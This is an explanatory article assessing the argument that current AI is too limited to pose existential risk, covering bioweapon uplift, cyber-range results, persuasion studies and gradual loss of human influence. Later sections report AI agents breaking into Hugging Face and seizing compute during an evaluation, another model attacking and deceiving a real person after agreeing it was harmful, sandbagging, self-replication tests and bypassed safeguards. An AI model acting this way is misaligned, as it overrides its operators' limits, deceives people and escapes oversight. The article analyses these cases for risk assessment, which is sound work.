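# The argument that current AI systems are too limited to pose an existential risk

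## What the argument claims and who makes it

People who make the capability-limits argument hold that artificial intelligence (AI) poses no existential risk, now or in the near future, because it lacks an ability that a catastrophe would require. They disagree about which ability that is. Some name general intelligence, others a body, the capacity to act without a human prompt, or the power to improve one's own design. In one version, a system that learns from a dataset reproduces what is typical in it and cannot abstract the best idea from it. Other sceptics make a different argument. They expect very capable machines but trust the machines' goals or human oversight.

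An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers differ on which losses qualify. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask how humanity might survive AI into the far future. They count three outcomes as a failure to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which machines hold political control but people keep considerable freedom in their private lives. They call an event that kills millions a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

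### How developers make current systems

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a network of adjustable numbers on a huge collection of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and after each round an automatic procedure called gradient descent shifts the numbers slightly to make the right token more probable. The resulting base model imitates its training text, producing outputs with roughly the same frequencies as that text. Programmers don't write its abilities in line by line. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading pessimist about AI, describes such systems as "grown rather than crafted" in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

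Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers that they write. They also ask people which of two answers is better and use the ratings for reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. With recent models, they also let the system write out a long chain of reasoning on a mathematical problem and reinforce the chains that end in a correct solution. The score then depends on correctness rather than resemblance to existing text, so calling a current system a pure imitator leaves out a stage of its training. Imitation does still leave traces. Soares's best guess is that chatbots invent case law because a legal brief with made-up cases looks more like a real brief than "I don't know" does.

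With tools, a model that produces only text can change a file or send a message. The software around the model can run programs the model has written, search the web, return the results to the model and repeat the cycle. "Current systems" here means the model together with its tools and that software, in use or in testing at a stated date.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI research so strongly that progress keeps accelerating. Cappelen and colleagues explain that once AI systems of roughly human intelligence can do the work of improving AI, each improvement also makes the next ones come faster. Many sceptics attack this idea as if the whole case for risk depended on it. Soares calls it plausible but "not central at all" to his thesis, which requires only that machines become smarter than people by some route.

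### Three premises and two conclusions

Written out, the argument runs:

1. An existential catastrophe through AI requires ability C.
2. Current systems lack C.
3. No system that anyone builds soon will have C.

Premises (1) and (2) together support the conclusion that today's systems cannot cause an existential catastrophe. Because this conclusion applies only to current systems, anyone who holds it has to check (2) again whenever a new system goes into testing. The claim that AI development will not lead to a catastrophe soon also requires (3), which is a forecast. Even a long list of present failures is compatible with systems acquiring C next year, or never. Evidence for (2) is relevant to (3) only if there is some explanation of why the systems lack C, for instance that the training method rules it out and that developers will keep using that method.

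C must also stand for the same ability throughout. If a sceptic picks something demanding, such as superintelligence (intelligence far beyond that of any human), (2) is easy to defend but (1) is hard. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on human survival, contradicts this version of (1) by holding that AI need not be superintelligent, general or even human-level to become a source of existential risk. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues count even fairly weak systems as powerful enough if they bring about extinction over hundreds of years. Consciousness is an even worse choice for C. Soares lists the belief that a machine must be conscious before it can be dangerous among the big misconceptions he meets. A modest C, such as the ability to help a malicious person who already has some expertise, makes (1) more credible but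 (2) and (3) harder to defend.

### The claim about today's systems

The blogger Noah Smith defended the narrower conclusion a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), published on his blog Noahpinion, he lists six ways in which humanity could die out fairly quickly (nuclear war, bioweapons, other weapons of mass destruction, mass suicide, extermination by robots, environmental catastrophe) and finds no plausible path from a language model to any of them. He argues that a language model only produces text, and only when somebody prompts it. He thinks no sane person would make a nuclear launch depend on a chatbot's text, and that any instructions it gave for a weapon would come from books and web pages that a determined reader could find without help. If a chatbot could talk people into destroying themselves, he argues, so could a cult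 leader or a despot, and he would rather make the command of the weapons robust than slow the technology. He grants that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, may one day exist and "might indeed kill us all". Researchers at Bath and Darmstadt have defended a conclusion like Smith's with an experimental study of so-called emergent abilities.

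Readers commenting on Smith's essay objected that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of the day. They had a point about specialists, and Smith had already conceded it for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist. But Smith was responding to a public mood. Many people had come to believe, because of language models, that destruction was close, and for them an argument about existing products was the right answer.

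Smith revisited the essay three years later in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He judges that he was probably right about the language models of early 2023, and thinks the essay would still hold if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", because a chatbot is a type of interface and a language model is a technology with many other uses. He had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and one that a model learns more easily than most because a program either works or does not. Models that write and run code from end to end do more than talk. Smith now worries most about bioterrorists with AI assistance, and still thinks a robot uprising is some way off. His description of the early 2023 systems was accurate, but it went out of date because he had applied it to language models in general, and because he had also written that nobody knew how to give one autonomy.

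### The forecast

Premise (3) has its own defenders. In 2022, Lukas Trötzmüller published interviews with 22 sceptics under the title *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*. ("EAs" are effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and gives AI risk unusual attention.) He recruited through the movement's online groups and took only people who doubted that general AI could plausibly lead to extinction without deliberate misuse, or who thought the movement overrated AI safety. Half of them had spent between 10 and 50 hours on the subject in total, and 55 per cent did not work with AI at all. Trötzmüller did not count how often each argument came up, so the interviews show the range of sceptical reasoning but give little evidence of which arguments are common.

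One of the fullest arguments in the collection is that current AI lacks an ingredient of general intelligence. The interviewee says that present algorithms, such as GPT-3 (an early language model from OpenAI), capture statistical relationships, but that general intelligence also needs something else, which nobody has identified. Evolution supplied it, perhaps because living creatures had to survive for a very long time in a world they didn't control. On this view, success at statistical learning is no evidence that the missing ingredient will be found soon. The interviewee thinks the field is no closer to it than it was five years earlier, and sees little difference between people who worry now and people who worried when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

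This argument works well against the inference from "GPT-3 mimics speech" to "superintelligence is closer than we think", but it gives less support to premise (3). If nobody knows what the ingredient is, nobody can measure the distance to it, so "no closer" needs evidence as much as "closer" does. The ingredient might also be unnecessary, or an engineer might stumble on it without understanding it, as the interviewee says evolution did.

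Other interviewees were more specific. One, who works in medicine, predicted that a machine asked when AGI will arrive would repeat an expert's answer from the internet and never reach a reasonable estimate of its own. Another saw no sign of self-improvement, because a system gets better at what developers train it to do but does not then improve its other abilities by itself. A translator, who still had to correct machine output every day, recalled that people had predicted the end of the profession for decades. The translator concluded only that dates are very hard to predict, which is much more cautious than (3).

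Much more prominent people also make forecasts of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that features many AI researchers, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks into chains of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third compared and merged the results. The models sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Two doctoral students then checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

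Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. On the question of how quickly decisive capability can emerge, 10 of the 21 optimistic chains, each from a different speaker, follow a pattern that the researchers label "No credible near-term path to superintelligence". These chains argue that current progress is narrow and gradual, that true general intelligence may require major breakthroughs beyond current deep learning, and that an existential catastrophe is therefore "not imminent or credible". The second step is too weak to support the conclusion, because the breakthroughs may not be needed, and even if they are, they could come soon. The interviews also span almost eight years, so "current progress" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

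Koçak and colleagues next paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and found contradictory conclusions in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They used the models to look for root disagreements in those 7,526, meaning disagreements that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed about whatever they happened to talk about, the two columns below would match.

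| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Speakers most often use premises about present facts, and they disagree comparatively little about those facts. Two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate illustrate this pattern. Yann LeCun considers catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence. According to the researchers' analysis, the two agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be bad. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a failure.

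For the capability-limits argument, this suggests that people disagree less often about (2) than about (3) or the causal story in (1). This conclusion is tentative because one podcast host chose the guests, language models did the sorting, and a fifth of the root disagreements do concern facts. The general result has some support, since the researchers note that an earlier project that kept opposing experts in discussion for months also traced their disagreement to causal models and forecasts.

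### The reply: successors, not chatbots

Soares can grant premise (2) without giving up anything important. He told Clearer Thinking that he was not arguing that language models would be a serious danger tomorrow, though he could not rule it out. He argues that developers are growing systems whose drives they cannot choose, and that deviations from what developers intended do little harm while the systems are weak. He fears that if developers keep going until the systems are smarter than people, the machines will rebuild the world for their own purposes and "we die as a side effect". Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, makes a similar argument. In a 2022 passage that Noahpinion quotes, he describes what "a sufficiently powerful intelligence" would do, rather than what any product on sale would do.

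Soares cites the history of the field against the forecast that such successors are far away. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go. An observer could have doubted that its method would scale to superintelligence, but language models arrived a few years later. Soares also points out that chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. He argues that intelligence seems to have thresholds and that nobody knows where the next one lies, so one would need positive knowledge of how intelligence works to be confident of a long wait.

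The same ignorance counts against confident alarm. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees complained that safety arguments take the jump from narrow to general systems for granted, and pointing out that the thresholds are unknown does not show that the jump is small. Soares accepts that the dates are uncertain. He says he could tell a story in which less than two years remain and another in which twelve do, and that people should start preparing in either case. A sceptic who rejects that advice has to give reasons for expecting a long delay, since a lack of proof that the delay will be short is not enough.

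Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also ties his concern to a level of ability rather than to current products. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls that level "powerful AI" and expects it to be "likely similar to today's LLMs in form", though he allows for other architectures. A proof that language models can never acquire C would undercut his main expectation, but it would affect Soares's position less because Soares already allows for a new approach.

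### A plateau or a delay

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers describe four ways that could happen. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to ever build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, powerful systems exist but have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

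The capability-limits argument fits best with Cappelen and colleagues' technical plateau, since both challenge the premise that AI becomes extremely powerful. But Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of a few thousand years and mean that AI *never* becomes that powerful, while most of the sceptics above say only "not soon". If C arrives in 2080, it will have been delayed rather than prevented, and survival will then depend on a ban, alignment or oversight. A delay helps only if people use the time. Soares recalls that in 2005 some people said general intelligence was at least 20 years away. He says they were right and that the alignment problem is still unsolved.

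The philosophers consider the possibility of a plateau. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate capacities with no common scale, in which case the idea of ever more intelligent machines may not be coherent. In response, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that one can at least conceive of a mind with human thoughts at a trillion times the speed. Their own objections are that AI may come to improve itself, that systems of about human intelligence could be enough to threaten humanity, and that the recent pace of progress, with the money and talent behind it, makes such systems likely before long. Only the last objection bears directly on the view of a sceptic who says such systems are not coming soon.

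Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. As an illustration, a sceptic who gives a technical plateau a 90 per cent chance still leaves a 10 per cent chance that survival depends on the other layers. The critic Leonard Dung has objected that there may be further ways to survive, so the method yields an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. A ban, alignment and oversight all take work in advance, while a technical plateau requires very little, so a society that wrongly counts on a plateau may have none of the other three ready.

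## Which abilities a catastrophe would require, and which of them current systems have

Premise (1) names a single ability C, but different routes to catastrophe require different abilities, so showing that current systems lack C rules out only the routes that need it. Somebody who wants to make a virus, for example, needs laboratory skills that an AI working against its operators might never use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts the routes by cause. In misuse, people do harm with AI, as with biological weapons and cyberattacks. In misalignment, a system pursues something its developers did not want, as when an AI acts against its operators. Systemic risks, such as a gradual loss of human influence, come from the way a whole society adopts AI and don't require any single system to behave badly.

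### How hard it is to end humanity

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, studied with an engineer and a mathematician whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then looked for scenarios that would refute this hypothesis.

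In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains why the team ruled out nuclear war as a cause of human extinction. The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not produce as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few of them to irradiate all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could not rule out two other scenarios. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone, although the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable if somebody produced a few hundred megatons of them without being stopped.

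Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after human society collapsed. He adds that somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He does not list originality, though designing a pathogen that could cause extinction would presumably require some.

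This list makes premise (1) more specific than an appeal to "general intelligence", and no current system comes close to the fourth item. But the team considered only deliberate attacks that kill everyone, and set aside the collapse of civilisation. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* objects that machines would take control first. Once they hold power, it argues, killing people takes no advanced technology, as historical genocides have demonstrated, and the machines would have unlimited time. This answers the point about isolated communities but doesn't explain how the machines would gain control, and Vermeer's second and third requirements still apply to that step.

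Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use an identity from probability theory to keep these questions apart. Let D be a civilisation-scale disaster to which AI contributes. Let E be an existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Then:

P(E) = P(D) × P(E | D) + P(E and not D)

Vermeer's findings lower P(E | D), the chance that a disaster leads to a permanent outcome, at least when that outcome is extinction. They don't affect the last term, which covers outcomes that occur without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula, and they insist that each step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence.

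### Biological weapons

In a biological attack, a person supplies the motive, the physical labour and the laboratory. The AI has to supply what that person lacks, which may be expert knowledge, a plan for several weeks of experiments, or help when an experiment fails. If the attacker only wants to reproduce a known virus, neither the attacker nor the AI needs a new idea. A randomised trial has tested something close to Noah Smith's claim that a chatbot's instructions add nothing to books and web pages.

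*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

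Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chances to a quarter or more than doubled them. The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

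In the chat logs, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, which may partly explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, look more worrying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In one AISI study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. On written questions about failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than human experts. AISI also says that novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model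 more did better.

Most of the conflict disappears once writing a feasible plan is distinguished from carrying it out. People in the trial had to do the practical work themselves. The claim about heavy users is harder to reconcile. Keen participants may both use a model more and work harder, and Hong and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between the amount of AI use and success at growing cells. The two sources agree on one weakness, since AISI also found that models struggled to design a complete piece of DNA from start to finish.

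Premise (2) is false if C is expert biological knowledge, but if C is the ability to enable a novice to make a virus, the trial gives (2) some support for the models of mid-2025. The trial did not test trained biologists working with AI, or the models of late 2026. It also left out safety filters, which would make the task harder for a novice. Testers at AISI have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have examined, though one model took more than seven hours of expert work, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

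Even a successful attack with a known virus would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, because human societies have survived every natural plague. An attacker who wanted to kill nearly everyone would need a pathogen worse than any nature has produced, so originality matters for this route.

### Cyberattack on a large scale

A cyberattack takes expert knowledge and a long plan but little physical equipment, because the target is a network of computers. AISI tests for these abilities on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish this range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps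 on average, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10.

These networks were easy targets because the testers had given the models access, nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

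A harder test followed in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its target, a simulated research company with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

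The institute gave the agents only a goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour not seen on any earlier range. This is the clearest evidence from the four routes that current systems have some originality. The setting was favourable, though, because a technique for breaking into a network either works or fails. This let the agents discard their bad ideas, but many problems offer no such check.

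For the December test, however, the testers had disabled the models' safeguards and one standard Windows protection, and no security team, human or automated, responded to the intrusion. A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than the institute had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

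ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes a major AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though part of the rise may be due to greater alertness. Developers can restrict their best models, but this protection doesn't last long. AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

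So premise (2) no longer holds when C is the ability to plan and carry out a long attack on a network. Premise (1) is the better defence here. Grey and Segerie class an attack that cripples a nation's financial system or infrastructure as catastrophic rather than existential, because people can recover from it. Permanent damage would require a failure to spread from electricity to communications, food and health care faster than anyone could contain it. Sienicki and Sienicki regard that as possible, but point out that a failure won't necessarily spread just because these systems are connected.

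### AI acting against its operators

This route requires the most abilities, because no human attacker can make up for what the machine lacks. Besides general capability, Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards, but not hostility.

Persistence is the ability to keep running when people try to shut a system down, for example by running copies elsewhere. AISI tests for it with simplified tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. Across 11 such evaluations, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. These two did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI judged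 that models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence under real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. It had no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously. The test results are also uncertain because models can deliberately underperform when told to, although AISI had not caught one doing so unprompted.

Persuasion matters because an AI system without a body would need people to carry out physical tasks for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. Debaters who came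 back after eight hours of coaching, with the chance to practise against the AI that had beaten them, still trailed by 4.1 points. In another experiment, the researchers offered participants £1 and the chance to give some of it to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence.

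The AI won by writing more and faster, not by finding a better argument. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. A system that could only reproduce typical arguments in large quantities might therefore be just as persuasive.

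Persuading volunteers in a study falls well short of recruiting accomplices and keeping a secret. The volunteers in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues talked for a median of 14 minutes about questions on which many had no strong commitment. When the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In podcast interviews analysed by Koçak and colleagues, Yann LeCun predicts that everyone will have a personal AI assistant at least as smart as the attacker's, which will block persuasive attacks like a spam filter. He adds that new technologies have always led to new defences. LeCun assumes that the defence will arrive in time, and Roman Yampolskiy replies that with an existential risk, unlike a computer break-in, nobody gets a second chance.

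In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents also reached systems outside their test environment. While working on a cybersecurity evaluation, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that the episode lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about AI risk, said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and he called the episode a significant loss of control.

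In August AISI found that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real target during one of AISI's tests, and to deceive a person there. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". Its researchers then restarted the model from a summary of its progress, which they edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In some cases the model agreed that going ahead would be harmful and then went ahead. It often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but never mistook a simulated target for a real one, a pattern AISI attributes to a bias from training. Anthropic said its own monitoring would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

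These incidents contradict the description of current AI systems as programs that produce text only when asked. The agents carried out long sequences of harmful actions that their operators had not requested, and at times used deception. If C is any of these abilities, current systems have it. But the agents were trying to complete a test, and there is no evidence in either incident that they wanted to hold on to power or hurt anyone. Neither incident involved physical control. The incidents are relevant mainly to the third of Vermeer's four requirements, and only to part of it.

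### Gradual loss of human influence

The last route may involve no attack. Sienicki and Sienicki describe three stages: people hand important decisions to AI, they lose the knowledge and institutions needed to take those decisions back, and eventually they have no realistic way to regain control. That would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone were alive and well fed.

A catastrophe that arises through delegation requires very little ability from an AI system, which only has to be useful and cheap enough for people to rely on it. The system doesn't need a secret plan, hidden copies of itself, or better ideas than is typical. People have already begun to delegate. According to AISI, over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

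A sceptic can answer that relying on a technology is familiar and reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that delegation alone proves nothing, because people may keep the right to decide, alternative suppliers and institutions that can change course. They also note that a failure to recover over some period does not show that recovery is impossible. The evidence for this route is therefore weaker than for the other three. Nobody has tested experimentally whether such reliance would be permanent, and the argument depends more on how institutions will behave over decades than on what any model can do.

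The table lists the abilities that each of the four routes requires. Its last column describes what AI systems could do at the end of 2026, using older results where no newer ones exist.

| Ability | Biological weapon | Cyberattack | AI against its operators | Gradual loss of influence | Have current systems shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Needed | Needed | Needed | Some | Yes, on tests |
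| Long plans | Needed, but a person can share the work | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Yes, in simulated attacks lasting many hours |
| Persistence | Not needed | Helpful | Needed | Not needed | In part, on simplified tasks |
| Persuasion | Not needed | Helpful | Needed | Helpful | Yes, in short text conversations |
| Physical means | A person supplies them | Hardly needed | Needed in the end | People hand them over | No |
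| Originality | Only for a pathogen worse than known ones | Against hardened targets | Probably helpful | Not needed | Some, where the system can check its ideas |

If the sceptic is right that a system trained on a dataset cannot get beyond what is typical in it, an extinction-level pathogen would be much less likely and the best-defended networks would be protected. But this limit would not block the gradual route, and it would only partly block a system from acting against its operators, because persistence and persuasion seem to depend more on speed and competent routine work than on originality. Originality is therefore a poor choice for C if premise (1) is meant to cover every route, and physical means would be a better one.

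### Physical power and human-run infrastructure

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence gives anyone much power by itself. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to knowledge that others accumulated and to the society that lets him use it. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. On this view, we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any one person to invent better weapons than an entire society can.

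Grace adds that a machine's power would depend on what people allow it to do. If it has no legal rights and its owners collect its earnings, it will have difficulty building up its own resources. In nature, too, more intelligent animals do not reliably rule less intelligent ones, as with elephants and gnats.

She also gives some of the counterarguments. AI systems can read much of what people have written, and she guesses that they will absorb information and coordinate with one another better than people do. Many systems working together might achieve what a single one could not. She concludes only that systems of roughly human ability would probably not destroy the world immediately, and would have more difficulty gaining power than many people imagine. This is close to the narrow conclusion about today's systems, and it does not rule out a catastrophe in the longer run.

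Sienicki and Sienicki accept that intelligence is not enough, but argue that if influence depends on access, a mediocre system in a critical position can matter more than a brilliant one in isolation. A model can also affect the world without any tools, as long as people or other software act on its output. Access can change quickly, because an operator can decide to connect a model to a bank account or a factory without waiting for a scientific discovery. A lack of physical power is thus a real limit on current systems, but people could remove it without making the systems more intelligent.

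Sceptics also argue that people can switch AI off, because it runs on data centres, power stations and chip factories that people operate. In many cases they can, but Sienicki and Sienicki name three conditions: somebody notices the danger in time, the activity is confined to machines that people can reach, and stopping it does not cause greater harm. The July incident raised doubts about the first condition, because OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. The third condition will become harder to meet if hospitals or banks come to rely on a system and keep no alternative.

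Vermeer's fourth requirement also matters because AI depends on infrastructure. A machine that destroyed human society would lose its electricity and its repair crews. One possible answer, based on Existential Risk Observatory's point about time, is that a system already in power could keep people working until it had replaced them. But that would require far more control than any current system has. For now, the need for human labour is a strong reason to doubt that AI could cause sudden extinction. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that people could permanently lose influence, because they would still be there to keep the power stations running.

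## What abstracting the best idea from a dataset would require

The claim that a system reproduces what is typical in its dataset and cannot abstract the best idea from it has no known author in exactly these words, but several writers have published something close. They don't all mean the same thing, because the claim runs together four abilities that a system can have separately. Suppose somebody gives a machine ten thousand essays about traffic jams and wants the best idea in them. The machine may need:

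- **representation**: encoding an idea apart from its wording, so that "charge drivers at rush hour" and "price roads by congestion" count as one proposal;
- **judgement**: scoring ideas by a standard;
- **selection**: putting forward the idea with the highest score even when another idea is more common;
- **combination**: joining parts of several essays into an idea better than any that a single essay contains.

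"Best" has no meaning without a standard. Road pricing might be the best idea in a dataset for shortening journeys and one of the worst for commuters on low wages. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes experiments in which AI proposed scientific theories from published papers. In the setting that favoured novelty, most of the proposed laws were absent from the retrieved papers, but they were riskier when the researchers checked them against later findings. Someone looking for novelty would therefore choose different theories from someone looking for accuracy. Both sceptics who say that a machine cannot find the best idea and people who reply that it can have to name the standard they are using.

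### Why imitation favours the common answer

The training of a base model involves no standard of quality. To keep the mathematics simple, treat each answer as a single unit instead of a string of tokens. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the human author actually wrote. If a share p(y) of authors give the answer y, and the model gives that answer a probability q(y), the average penalty is:

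L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies exactly.

In a simple example, 60 per cent of authors answer a question with A, which is worth 40 marks out of 100, 30 per cent with B, worth 60, and 10 per cent with C, worth 90. A model that copies these frequencies has an average training penalty of 0.90, using natural logarithms. A model that gave C a probability of 80 per cent, and A and B 10 per cent each, would average 82 marks, but its penalty would rise to 2.09. Further training on the same data would push it back towards the worse answers. This is the soundest part of the sceptic's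 case, and it holds however large the dataset is.

A model that samples from the frequencies it has learned need not produce an average idea. It gives the excellent answer C one time in ten, though nothing distinguishes that answer from the others, and its answers average 51 marks, which is more than the typical answer is worth. The philosopher Armin Schulz argues instead, in *AI's growing threat to challenging ideas*, that language models reproduce people's average outputs and so tend towards the conventional.

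A setting called temperature changes how a trained model samples. Temperature T turns each probability p into p^(1/T), then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, for instance, squaring probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 78, 20 and 2 per cent.

| Temperature | A (40 marks) | B (60 marks) | C (90 marks) | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 56 |
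| 1 (plain sampling) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 51 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 45 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40 |

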